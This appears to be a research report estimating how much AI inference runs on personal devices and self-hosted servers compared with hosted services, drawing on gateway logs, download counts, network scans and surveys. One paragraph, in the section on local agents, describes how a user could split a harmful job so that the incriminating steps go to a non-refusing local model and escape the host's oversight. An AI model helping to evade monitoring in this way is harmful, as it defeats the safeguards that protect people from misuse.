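Four kinds of personal computer offer this much memory: Nvidia's DGX Spark and related machines, small desktops with AMD's Strix Halo chip (AMD sells its own as the Ryzen AI Halo), high-memory Macs, and the new RTX Spark machines. The RTX Spark laptops began shipping on October 16, 2026, starting at $2,599, according to Roach (2026), in *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*. Desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI followed on November 18, and Walker (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, says more are coming from Acer, Gigabyte, HP and Microsoft.

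None of these companies appears to publish sales by memory size. Even a sales figure for RTX Spark would overstate the number of machines in this tier, because 128 GB is the maximum and the cheaper versions have less.

Apple sells about 25 million Macs a year, so if one in a hundred had 128 GB of memory or more, that would add 250,000 such machines annually. In total, there are probably between a few hundred thousand and a couple of million personal machines with that much memory. That is far fewer than the number of phones, but they are the personal machines best suited to running a capable agent all night.

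### How built-in models work

Most people who run a model on their own device will never choose or download one, because it arrives with the operating system.

Apple developed its third generation of models with Google. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026), Apple distilled them from Google's Gemini models, meaning it trained them on the larger models' outputs. Two of the five models run on the device. The smaller, AFM 3 Core, is a dense model with 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, uses 1 to 4 billion at a time, and handles jobs such as dictation and reading aloud in a natural voice. It runs only on Apple's more powerful devices.

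A 20-billion-parameter model would take up about 10 GB at 4 bits, too much for a phone's working memory. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps. Reading from flash is too slow for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, which may need different experts for every token. Apple's model instead selects a set of experts when it processes the prompt and loads them into working memory beside the weights it always uses. It changes the selection only occasionally while generating text, so it can't use the best experts for each token.

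Harder requests go to Apple's three server models. One generates and edits images, one handles general tasks, and the strongest, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, does complex reasoning and agent work on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. These requests are hosted, but all three models run in what Apple calls Private Cloud Compute, a system designed so that nobody, including Apple, can keep or see the user's data.

Apple also makes it easy for app developers to use models that don't run on the device. Its Foundation Models framework lets an app call the on-device model, Apple's server models, or outside models such as Claude and Gemini, and switch between them within a single session. Developers in Apple's small-business program whose apps have fewer than 2 million downloads can use the Apple server models for free, so cost is no longer a reason for them to prefer the on-device model.

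Android apps get Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore instead of carrying their own copy, according to NineTwoThree (2026), a software agency. The newest phones use the model to tidy up dictated speech and to build small home-screen panels from a description. A phone can support the model without having every feature. Samsung's foldables run Gemini Nano 4, but in August only the Pixel 11 phones had those two features. The main Gemini assistant answers most questions from Google's servers.

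Chrome downloads a separate copy of Gemini Nano to desktop computers, and websites can use it to summarize or rewrite text. Google also uses it to detect scams. The model analyzes a suspicious page on the user's machine, and Chrome then sends a few signals, such as the page's apparent purpose, to Google's servers, which determine whether the page is a scam. Microsoft's equivalent on Copilot+ PCs is Phi Silica, a model with 3.3 billion parameters that summarizes and rewrites text on the NPU. Questions to Microsoft's Copilot assistant normally go to the cloud.

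In all of these systems, short, frequent jobs tend to run on the device, while long reasoning and open-ended questions go to a server. The jobs sent to a server also use the most tokens, so local use makes up a smaller share of tokens than of jobs.

### Local but within the maker's reach

A maker can control a built-in model without seeing the requests, as Apple does. Apple surrounds its own models with separate guardrail models, which are tuned to different languages and can be revised in an update. It can also remove a capability. *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27* (2026) quotes Apple's notice that ImageCreator, an interface that let apps generate images, would stop working in iOS 27 and related Apple operating systems. Developers had to switch to a standard panel that the operating system manages.

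This control is weaker than the control a company has over a model on its own servers. An update can take weeks to reach most phones, and some owners never install it. The maker also lacks logs that could show patterns of misuse, so it must rely on its own testing and outside reports. It can't easily cut off one abusive user while leaving the model in place for everyone else.

On Android, a built-in model and a downloaded one can differ very little. Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4 (Chou and Chang, 2026, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*), which is open-weight. A phone owner can use Gemini Nano 4 through AICore, where Google can filter or withdraw it, or download Gemma 4 and run it in another app, where Google can do neither. The maker's control therefore depends on people using the model that came with the phone, as most presumably will, since few have any reason to look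 for an alternative.

### Theoretical capacity and actual use

If all these devices generated text day and night, they would produce a very large number of tokens. The table's speeds are rough assumptions for a model that suits each device, and the device counts are the estimates above, with half a million assumed for the largest machines.

| Devices | Rough number | Tokens per second each | Tokens per day if all ran nonstop |
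|---|---|---|---|
| Phones with a built-in Apple or Google model | 600 million | 10 | 520 trillion |
| PCs with 16 GB or more | 260 million | 10 | 225 trillion |
| Gaming cards with 16 GB or more | 20 million | 30 | 52 trillion |
| Machines with 128 GB or more | 0.5 million | 11 | 0.5 trillion |

The total is about 800 trillion tokens a day, some 400 times what Meta's employees use. The gaming cards alone would have slightly more raw computing power than the roughly 3.1 million H100s that the five leading developers may have used for inference at the end of 2025. An RTX 5070 Ti can do about 18% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 20 million such cards would equal about 3.5 million H100s.

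None of this capacity is in steady use. A phone that generated text around the clock would overheat and drain its battery within hours. If each phone generated 1,000 tokens a day, it would run for 100 seconds, and all 600 million would produce 0.6 trillion tokens a day, about a thousandth of their theoretical output. If one gaming-card owner in twenty ran a model for 15 minutes a day, the average computing power in use would be about 1,850 H100-equivalents, out of a theoretical 3.5 million.

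Those usage rates are invented, because the makers disclose almost no data on actual use. Google's figure of 140 million counts the devices on which Gemini Nano is available, whether or not anyone uses it. Apple reports how human graders rated its models but not how many requests the models handle. Device counts therefore give an upper limit so high that it hardly narrows the estimate. Local use is limited by what the models can do, what software calls them and what people prefer, rather than by the number of devices.

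### Why the first wave of AI hardware changed little

IDC, which sells research to device makers and has no obvious reason to play down their products, reached a discouraging conclusion. At its conference in Boston on April 8, 2026, its analysts Mainelli and Ma (2026), in *Agents at the Edge*, judged that the first wave of AI hardware in devices "didn't shift much inference from the cloud." They gave four reasons:

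- The companies behind the operating systems promised more features than they delivered.
- Independent software makers didn't write their programs to use the NPU.
- Running AI on the device hadn't turned out cheaper than using the cloud.
- Cloud models remained vastly better.

The judgment comes from a slide presentation that gives no measurement of how much inference actually moved, but it fits the other evidence. People who bought a new laptop in 2025 often got an NPU without asking for one. A software company that wanted its AI feature to work for every customer still needed a server for those with older machines. Once it had paid for the server, it had little reason to build a second, weaker version for the NPU.

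Some of this has changed since April. Apple's new models and framework give developers more to work with, which affects the first two reasons. Higher memory prices have made the cost problem worse, and the quality gap remains.

Mainelli and Ma think agents could give on-device AI a second chance. An agent that reads a person's mail, calendar and files needs permissions and personal memory, which are often easiest to manage on the device. It also works through many small steps, and sending each one to the cloud costs money and adds delay. Mainelli and Ma expect the device's ordinary processor and graphics chip to matter for agents, as well as the NPU. Better quantization and a growing number of suitable machines, which they count as achievements of the first wave, should also help.

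Even so, they predict a hybrid in which the device handles continuous sensing and coordination and passes the heavy reasoning to the cloud. If they are right, the number of local inference calls could grow a great deal while most difficult requests still go to the cloud.

### Local agents that call hosted models

The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was called Clawdbot and Moltbot early in 2026. It runs on the owner's computer, takes instructions through chat apps, and can use files, a browser and other programs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it probably the most important software release ever. Mainelli and Ma described it as niche for now, but said China was the place to watch.

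OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine, but the model it uses doesn't have to, even though people often describe OpenClaw as "local AI". The owner chooses the model. At each step, OpenClaw sends the model the instructions, the relevant text from files or web pages, and the results of earlier actions. The model replies with the next action, which OpenClaw carries out on the owner's machine. All of that text passes through a serving point if the model is Claude or GPT, but it can stay on the machine if the model is Qwen3.8 27B running on the owner's graphics card.

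Small models do worst on long tasks with many steps, so owners have a strong reason to choose a hosted model for such tasks. A local model is an easier choice for simple, repetitive work on a machine that is always on. Walker, at Nvidia, promotes the RTX Spark desktops for this kind of work, noting that local models avoid per-token charges.

There seem to be no public figures on how often local agents call hosted models. They would be hard to collect, since a hosting company sees only the calls that reach it and a call to a local model leaves no record outside the machine. The hosted share would also depend heavily on whether it was measured in calls or tokens. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls of 2,000 tokens each to a local model that sorts messages, and 10 calls of 25,000 tokens each to a hosted model that plans and writes. Three quarters of the calls are local, but the hosted model handles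 81% of the tokens.

An agent that mixes local and hosted models is better for oversight than a fully local one, because the hosting company still sees much of the work. But the owner decides which parts the company sees, so someone with a harmful aim could send the innocent-looking parts of a job to a strong hosted model and give the incriminating ones to a local model that doesn't refuse. This would work only if the local model could handle those steps.

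## Traffic logs, downloads and network scans

Device counts measure the capacity for local inference but provide almost no information about its use. Three kinds of record come closer to measuring use: logs from gateways that route requests to models, download counts from sites that distribute weights, and internet scans for machines running model software. The logs are the most precise, but they include no local inference. Download counts and scans do cover self-hosted models, but neither measures how much text those models generate.

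### Gateways

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) study more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a large gateway. At the time, OpenRouter served over 5 million developers and offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers. It handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in late November 2025, compared with an average of 8.6 trillion a day for OpenAI's own API in October. OpenRouter's traffic then grew 29-fold in a year, to 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

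The full study put open-weight models at about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) covers the ten largest developers on OpenRouter and reports that open-weight models' share of those developers' tokens rose from 40% in March 2026 to 60% by mid-June. The investor Tunguz found a higher share that June, 69.1%, counting only traffic from models named in the data.

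Counting tokens favors cheap models. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion tokens in that November week, 31% of everything on OpenRouter. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early September, the ten leading models processed about 76 trillion tokens, of which 8.7 trillion went to free versions of MiniMax M3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A developer might run a large number of documents through a free model without ever having considered paying Anthropic to process them. OpenRouter also leaves out requests that customers keep private, and warns that its rankings don't describe the whole market.

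News reports on OpenRouter often give the share of Chinese models, which is not the same as the share of open-weight models. Yicai Global's total of 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models also seems to cover only the six in the week's top nine.

Vercel's gateway mainly carries traffic from companies' finished products. The table combines figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) with the August figures from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

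| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Kitson gives 13% for April, so Vercel has probably revised its figures since the earlier reports. The difference is small compared with the increase. "Spending" here means tokens multiplied by list prices, which may differ from what customers paid.

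Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculates that the average closed token cost 7.8 times as much as the average open-weight one in August. The same calculation gives a ratio of 10 for June and about 6 for July. The gap narrowed in July because customers began to use Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 for agent work, and these models cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek. They were the first open-weight models on the gateway to account for a noticeable amount of spending as well as volume.

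Use of closed models can grow even while open-weight models gain share. Vercel's total volume grew by 59% in July, so for every 100 tokens it handled in June, it handled 159 in July. On that scale, open-weight models rose from 29 tokens to 57, and all other models rose from 71 to 102. The other models therefore added slightly more tokens than the open-weight models did, even though their share fell.

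All of this traffic is hosted. Vercel's volume figures count only traffic to four developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. They leave out a Qwen model running at Together AI, for example, so they understate the open-weight share. Each request they count passed through Vercel and then through the service of the model's developer, which in all four cases is a Chinese company. There is still a serving point, but it has moved to a company over which a US regulator has less power.

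The software company Databricks publishes similar figures for its own gateway, which more than 10,000 organizations use, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. This comparison covers only models that Databricks hosts, so it also excludes self-hosting.

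Open-weight models' share of tokens moved in the same direction on all three gateways, but its size differed. In mid-2026 it was 60–69% on OpenRouter, about a third on Vercel and 7% on Databricks. The most likely reason is that the gateways have different customers. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices daily and switch quickly, while Databricks sells to large organizations that change suppliers slowly.

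Gateway customers are also unusual, because a gateway appeals most to people who want to mix models. Someone who wants only Claude can buy it from Anthropic. Constellation Research notes that Vercel's heaviest users, with more than 10 million requests a month, regularly use an average of 35 models. ChatGPT's consumer traffic doesn't pass through gateways. Open-weight models can therefore account for most tokens on OpenRouter but only a small share of hosted tokens worldwide.

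### The suspension of Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a natural test of whether customers who lose a closed model switch to one whose weights nobody can take away. It began on June 12, three days after the model's release, and ended on July 1, as Vercel's account of the traffic confirms.

The Fable suspension probably explains little of GLM-5.2's growth, although the timing fits. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available through its API on June 16, four days into the suspension, and the model's daily volume on Vercel grew about 50-fold by the end of the month. Such large multiples are normal for a new model, which starts from almost nothing. There was also little Fable traffic to redirect. In its first four days, Fable received 22 requests for every 100 that went to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and Opus stayed available throughout the suspension.

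The open-weight share didn't jump during the suspension and fall afterward, either. On June 24, in the middle of the suspension, open-weight models had 28.4% of Vercel's tokens, about the same as their average for the month. Their share grew faster after Fable came back. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June and returned to 65% in July, roughly what one would expect if an expensive model was unavailable for a few weeks.

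When Fable returned, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Vercel concludes that the work returned but the customers changed. Another possible explanation is that most teams hadn't had time to try the model in the four days before it became unavailable. The figure doesn't show where the original users went.

In August, nine in ten teams that had been using Fable chose to cut back, and Kitson reports that more of them switched to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. Customers who suddenly lose access, rather than choosing to leave, may behave differently because they have reason to worry that it will happen again.

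Some users may have moved to self-hosting, which wouldn't appear in a gateway's logs. A bank that decided in June to reduce its dependence on American suppliers would also need months to order and install servers. The traffic data don't cover Mythos 5, the other model that Anthropic withdrew. On the available evidence, the suspension had no clear effect on the use of open-weight models, and its effect on self-hosting is unknown.

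### Companies that host open weights

Gateways handle only part of the traffic to hosted open-weight models, because many customers buy directly from a host. Constellation Research reports that Together AI's API handled more than 400 trillion tokens a month by August 2026, or about 13 trillion a day, and that Fireworks handled more than 40 trillion a day. Fireworks alone had more traffic in August than OpenRouter did three months later. Adding the gateways' totals to the hosts' would count some requests twice, because gateways send some of their requests to hosts like these.

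Both companies' figures may be unreliable. Together AI's traffic supposedly grew from 30 billion tokens a month to 400 trillion in nine months, a 13,000-fold increase. The company was already well established at the start, so the lower figure is probably wrong or covers only a small part of its business.

Sources disagree on what Fireworks' 40 trillion figure includes. Constellation Research treats it as the company's whole traffic and adds that over 95% comes from models specialized on customers' own data. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, takes it as only the traffic to customized models and expects the total to be well above 100 trillion. But if those models handled over 95% of the traffic, the total would be about 42 trillion at most. The 95% share and Lambert's total can't both be right unless the mix has changed a lot since August.

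Revenue offers a rough check on these token volumes. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that both hosts had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue by August. At 40 trillion tokens a day, $1 billion a year is about 7 cents per million tokens, close to SemiAnalysis' lowest cost estimates for running a trillion-parameter model. At 100 trillion a day, it would be under 3 cents. The higher volume is possible if revenue has grown since August, or if many of the tokens come from small models or from context the host has already processed. The 40 trillion figure is safer to use.

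Lambert, who studies open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers all measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise." He uses Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten as indicators of the open-model market because their businesses depend on it. Amazon and Microsoft probably host a lot of open-weight traffic too, but he has not seen either publish a figure for it. Amazon's total traffic is certainly large. Activant Capital reports that Amazon's cloud served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all earlier years combined.

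Without those figures, nobody can calculate how concentrated hosting is. Volume is probably concentrated, since two startups alone handle over 50 trillion tokens a day, but users probably still have many hosts to choose from. OpenRouter's 60-odd providers include developers as well as independent hosts, and many offer the same open-weight models. Rules for the five or ten largest hosts might therefore cover most of the tokens, but a user banned by one of them could still find another host.

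### What a download count measures

Self-hosting normally starts with a download, and most downloads of open weights come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models there. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures from Hugging Face for November 2023 to July 2025 and removed abnormal spikes from them. Since then, they have used their own software to record each model's total downloads every day.

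By March 2026, the models had reached 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year before. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 1.15 billion of these, American ones for 723 million and European ones for 163 million. These three figures add up to the 2.04 billion total. The report also contains a total of over 3 billion, with no explanation of the difference.

These numbers are far too large to be user counts. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, including requests from programs, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls the result "a very noisy metric." In February 2026, models from nine developers had about 225 million downloads. The whole site had 13 million registered users in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). That would be about 17 downloads of these models in one month for every registered user, including those who use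 the site for other things. People can download many models without an account, but automated requests more likely explain most of the excess.

The problem is even clearer with the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, had been downloaded 11.7 million times by late May 2026. If each download had gone to a separate eight-chip server, those servers would have needed 94 million data-center chips. But all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s.

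Software testing explains part of this. Programmers set up automatic tests that run whenever someone changes the code, and if the program uses a language model, each test may download the model again. A test that does this 50 times a day adds 1,500 downloads a month without anyone reading the model's output. Temporary cloud machines that load a model each time they start can also add repeated downloads.

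Download counts can also understate use. A hospital can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and let 2,000 employees use it for years. Cloud companies keep their own copies for customers. Chinese users can get models from ModelScope, a similar site whose downloads aren't included in Hugging Face's count. Lambert and Brand believe the broad trends are still sound because other adoption data show similar patterns.

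Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 851,000 models that together accounted for 97.6% of all downloads on Hugging Face. They also treat downloads as the closest available proxy for adoption. Downloads seem reasonable for comparing two similar models, but they are unsuitable for comparing local with hosted inference, because a downloaded model could generate no tokens or several trillion.

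### What people download, and where it could run

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, and those with 7 to 9 billion account for a third of the total. Models of that size fit on a 16 GB laptop or an ordinary gaming graphics card.

Most of these downloads could therefore run on a personal machine, but they may not, because small models are also the cheapest to run on a rented server and the obvious choice for an automatic test. Small models also get more downloads partly because developers release many more of them. Hugging Face cites a comparison that allows for this, in which the typical leading model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical one with more than 100 billion.

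The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of very large downloads pulled up the average, but the typical model was still small enough to run on a laptop. These figures cover many kinds of model, including ones that sort documents or improve search results, so the median is a poor guide to the size of downloaded chatbots.

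Comparing downloads with gateway traffic tells us more. The two lists of popular models are strikingly different:

| Developer | Downloads by March 2026 | Share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 942 million | Less than DeepSeek in January 2026 |
| Meta (Llama) | 476 million | 37% in January 2025, zero by August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 128 million in January 2026 | 31% in January 2026 |
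| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Very few | 27% in January 2026 |

The OpenRouter shares in the table come from monthly top-ten lists, so "zero" means no Llama model made the list. Even so, OpenRouter traffic and downloads differ greatly. Developers who use OpenRouter choose big models they couldn't easily run themselves, and Xiaomi's model reached 27% of the traffic within weeks of its release, though few people downloaded it. People kept downloading Llama's small models long after those models had disappeared from OpenRouter's list.

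Some of those Llama downloads must come from old tests that nobody has updated. But one would also expect this pattern if people who use small models tend to run them on their own machines or rented servers, since a model that fits on a laptop doesn't need a gateway. This is probably the best evidence in the download data of substantial self-hosting, although it doesn't show how many users or tokens are involved.

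Changes in hosted traffic are therefore also a poor guide to changes in local use. When someone switches from a hosted small Qwen model to one running at home, the open-weight share of the gateway's traffic may fall even as local use rises.

### Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp

People who run a model on a personal computer mostly use software made for the purpose. The free program llama.cpp runs quantized models on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Ollama and LM Studio build on it and are easier to install and use. Counting the users of these programs would be a better measure of use on personal computers than counting all downloads, because hosts with data-center chips normally use other software.

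The public counters have the same weakness as Hugging Face's, though. Ollama distributes models from its own library, which showed more than 100 million downloads for Llama 3.1 by late 2025. That can't be 100 million people, given how few have heard of the program. Anyone who reinstalls Ollama on a new virtual machine every day adds a download each time. Stars on GitHub, where programmers share code, are also a poor measure of how many people use a program. Ollama had over 150,000 by late 2025, but a star is a bookmark, and most users never leave one.

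The programs' makers could count installations or requests for updates, but not the conversations that stay on a user's machine.

Developers' download counts also miss many local users, who often download converted copies instead of the original files. Volunteers convert new models to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, and publish the smaller, quantized copies under their own names. If a volunteer downloads a new Qwen model once and 5,000 people download the converted copy, Qwen's official page records one download. Lambert and Brand exclude such copies when they count the new models developers have built on an existing one, since a copy in another format isn't a new model.

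These converted copies would be the best sign of local use in the download data, but there is no published total for them alone. Hugging Face reports that models from developers unaffiliated with a company or institution made up 39% of all downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Converting and redistributing models is one of these developers' main activities, so the increase is consistent with growth in local use. But they also publish models they have adapted to new purposes, and some downloads of their models go to servers.

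### Scans for exposed servers

The only direct observations of self-hosted models come from internet scans. By default, Ollama answers only programs on the same machine, but some users let it accept requests from anywhere without a password. Companies that scan the internet for security purposes can find these servers and list the models on them.

In *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, the security firm SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys reported finding about 175,000 different hosts running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days of such observations. China had roughly 30% of them, and the United States and Germany also had large numbers. Most of the models were from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, which is closer to the download data than to OpenRouter's rankings. Nearly half of the hosts had models that could call tools, which lets a model use other software to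 run code or fetch data.

The 175,000 hosts weren't all online at once. About 23,000 accounted for most of the observations, while many others appeared only briefly. Some of those were probably short experiments. Others may be duplicates, because home internet providers sometimes change their customers' addresses, and a computer that returns under a new address can look like a new host. The 23,000 figure is therefore a better guide to how many exposed servers were running on a typical day.

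Even the larger number almost certainly underestimates the total number of self-hosted servers. A scan can't find a computer behind a home router, a hospital's server behind a firewall or a phone in airplane mode. It also misses any server that requires a password, as a competent company's would. The study looked for Ollama, so its total leaves out people who use other software. These omissions must far outnumber the duplicates.

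The scan also shows only that a model is available on a server, not whether anyone uses it. If all 175,000 exposed hosts ran around the clock at 11 tokens a second, the speed of a GB10 desktop with Qwen3.8 27B, they would produce about 166 billion output tokens a day. With eight input tokens for each output token, the total would be 1.5 trillion, or 5% of OpenRouter's traffic in November 2026. Some of the hosts may be much faster than a GB10, but most are surely idle for most of the day.

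Exposed servers matter more as a security problem than as a share of the world's inference. An estimate of local use depends on how many servers the scans can't reach. If one self-hosted machine in 20 is exposed, 175,000 exposed hosts imply 3.5 million machines; if one in 200 is, they imply 35 million. The study gives no basis for choosing between those ratios, because owners who leave a server open to strangers are probably less experienced or less careful than those who don't.

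## Surveys of companies and developers

Surveys can cover use that doesn't appear in outside companies' logs, such as a hospital running a model on its own servers. But most surveys ask which models people use, and few ask where those models run. Even on the simpler question of which models people use, published figures for open-weight use range from 11% to 79%.

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, an annual report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimated that open-weight models accounted for 11% of American companies' language-model use. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* found that 79% of developers use at least one open-weight model. Both figures can be right, because Menlo measured the share of use and SlashData the share of users. A developer who sends 95% of requests to Claude and 5% to a Qwen model would count as an open-weight user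 in SlashData's figure, but only 5% of that developer's use would count as open-weight in Menlo's.

Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, a machine-generated compilation, lists more such figures, including one from Databricks' records of its own customers and one from the survey behind McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*. That survey covered more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, and its sponsors included the Mozilla Foundation. Amplify Partners, another venture capital firm, gives a figure for AI engineers in *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026).

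| Figure | What it is a share of | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | American companies' use of language models | November 2025 | Tully and colleagues |
| 45% | AI engineers who use an open-weight model | 2026 | Amplify Partners |
| 63% | Organizations that used an open model | Reported in 2025 | McKinsey |
| 76% | Companies using language models on Databricks that chose at least one open model | February 2023 to March 2024 | Databricks |
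| 79% | Developers adding AI features who use an open model | May 2026 | SlashData |

Only the 11% leaves the other 89% to closed models. The rest count users, and most users of open models also use closed ones.

### Menlo Ventures' series

Menlo Ventures has run four comparable surveys in about two years. The 2025 figures come from Menlo Ventures (2025) and Tully and colleagues, and the newest come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026).

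| Survey | Sample | Open-weight share | Unit, as Menlo describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 600 US IT decision-makers at firms with 50 or more employees | 19% | Usage |
| June–July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large enterprises | 13% | Production usage, "not spend" |
| November 2025 | 495 US enterprise decision-makers | 11% | Approximate spending, estimated from API usage |
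| September 2026 | About 400 US enterprise decision-makers | 19% | Tokens |

In both 2025 surveys, respondents reported how much of their AI work each model handled, and Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's application. The decline from 19% to 11% is less certain than it appears in the table. With 150 respondents, an estimate of 13% has a margin of error of roughly five points. That sample also included startups, and its enterprises all had at least 5,000 employees.

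It is also unclear whether these shares measure spending or tokens. Tully and colleagues described theirs as approximating dollars spent. But 岳 (2026), citing Menlo's new report in a Chinese business newspaper article, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, writes that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The same 11% seems to have been used as both a share of spending and a share of tokens.

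The 2026 figures are at least consistent with one another. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another Chinese account of the report, says that use of open-weight tokens grew 22.5 times and use of closed ones 12.1 times. Those rates would raise an open-weight share of 11% to 18.7%. At Menlo's average prices per million tokens, $0.13 for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones, 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of spending. But few managers could state their company's token use that precisely, so Menlo presumably combined their answers with other data, as it did in 2025 with companies' published finances.

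The growth is weak evidence about how much companies self-host. Menlo's total for open-weight models is about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, or 97 trillion a day. Together AI and Fireworks reported a combined total of more than 50 trillion a day in August, so hosting companies could account for most of Menlo's total. The 2025 method may also undercount companies that host their own models. A bank might include a model on its own servers when it describes its workloads, but it pays no API bill for that model, so converting workloads to dollars could leave the model out.

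Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which does best when companies buy closed models. Menlo's November 2025 survey put Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. Two months later, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI.

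Each firm's survey thus gave first place to a company the firm had invested in. This could reflect different samples rather than bias, because a16z surveyed only very large companies and excluded AI coding startups, which use Claude heavily. Both firms disclose their stakes. Menlo also owns part of OpenRouter, which carries a lot of open-weight traffic, so its interests don't all favor closed models. Even so, a low open-weight share reported by either firm calls for some caution.

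### Mozilla and SlashData's developers

Mozilla has the opposite interest, since it campaigns for open AI. Its survey with SlashData in May 2026 covered 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% only open models and 21% only closed ones.

Many developers had not got beyond testing. Of those who used open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in a finished application that people use, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. More developers used open models than closed ones, but slightly fewer had one in production, about 40% of all the developers compared with 45%. These last two figures come from multiplying each production rate by the share of developers who used that type of model.

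Amplify and the software companies Notion and Vercel surveyed more than 1,000 engineers. More than 90% of those who used open-weight models also used closed ones, so fewer than 5% of all respondents used only open models, compared with 29% in SlashData's survey. Much of the difference is probably due to who was surveyed. Founders and AI engineers were the largest group in Amplify's survey, while SlashData's was global and may include many students and hobbyists. In Greater China and East Asia, 89% of SlashData's respondents used open models.

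### Where the models run

An open model in production may run on the developer's laptop, on a rented server or on a service such as Together AI, and SlashData's figures of 79% and 51% do not separate these cases. Amplify came closer to separating them by asking engineers which parts of their AI software they had built and which they had bought. Inference was the part they most often bought and least often built, with 45% having bought it and 23% having built it.

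That 23% is probably the best published indication of how common self-hosting is among AI engineers. It includes both rented and owned machines, so it fits the middle meaning of "outside" better than the narrow one. A team that serves one small model counts the same as a team that serves all its models itself.

The annual survey by Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, has a much higher figure. Stack Overflow asked people who use or build AI agents which tools for "AI agent orchestration or agent frameworks" they had used in the past year, and 51.1% chose Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. But only 3,758 of the survey's roughly 49,000 respondents answered that question, so those Ollama users number about 1,900, or 4% of all respondents. The true share is probably higher, because only people who worked with agents were asked, but the figure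 also includes anyone who tried Ollama just once that year. Respondents also choose to take part, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes, so they aren't a random sample of developers.

JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. It found that 90% used AI coding agents at work at least weekly, counting "local agents or remote cloud agents". "Local" refers to where the agent runs, and its model may run elsewhere, so a high figure for local agents would not show that local inference is common.

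In an a16z survey of 100 executives at firms in the Global 2000, a list of the world's biggest public companies, about 80% were comfortable with direct hosting. This apparently means using models on the developer's own servers instead of through a cloud company. The figure was about 40% in March 2024. An outside firm picked the executives from its database, and a16z warns that the sample may overrepresent companies that are ahead in adopting AI. Comfort also doesn't measure use, since a company comfortable with OpenAI's servers may still run something on its own. But the doubling in two years suggests that distrust of the developers is driving fewer large companies toward self-hosting than before.

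### Plans and what followed

For its *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 102 people in September who worked at organizations with at least 100 employees or consulted for them. Of the 62 who planned to adopt a new computing platform within a year and named one, 8% (about five people) were considering an "on-prem or colocated GPU cluster" and 5% (about three) a "custom open-source self-managed stack". Google Cloud and Oracle's cloud each had 31%, and respondents could choose several platforms. These answers show little interest in *new* on-premises systems, but they don't measure how many exist, since some of the other companies may already own clusters and not need another.

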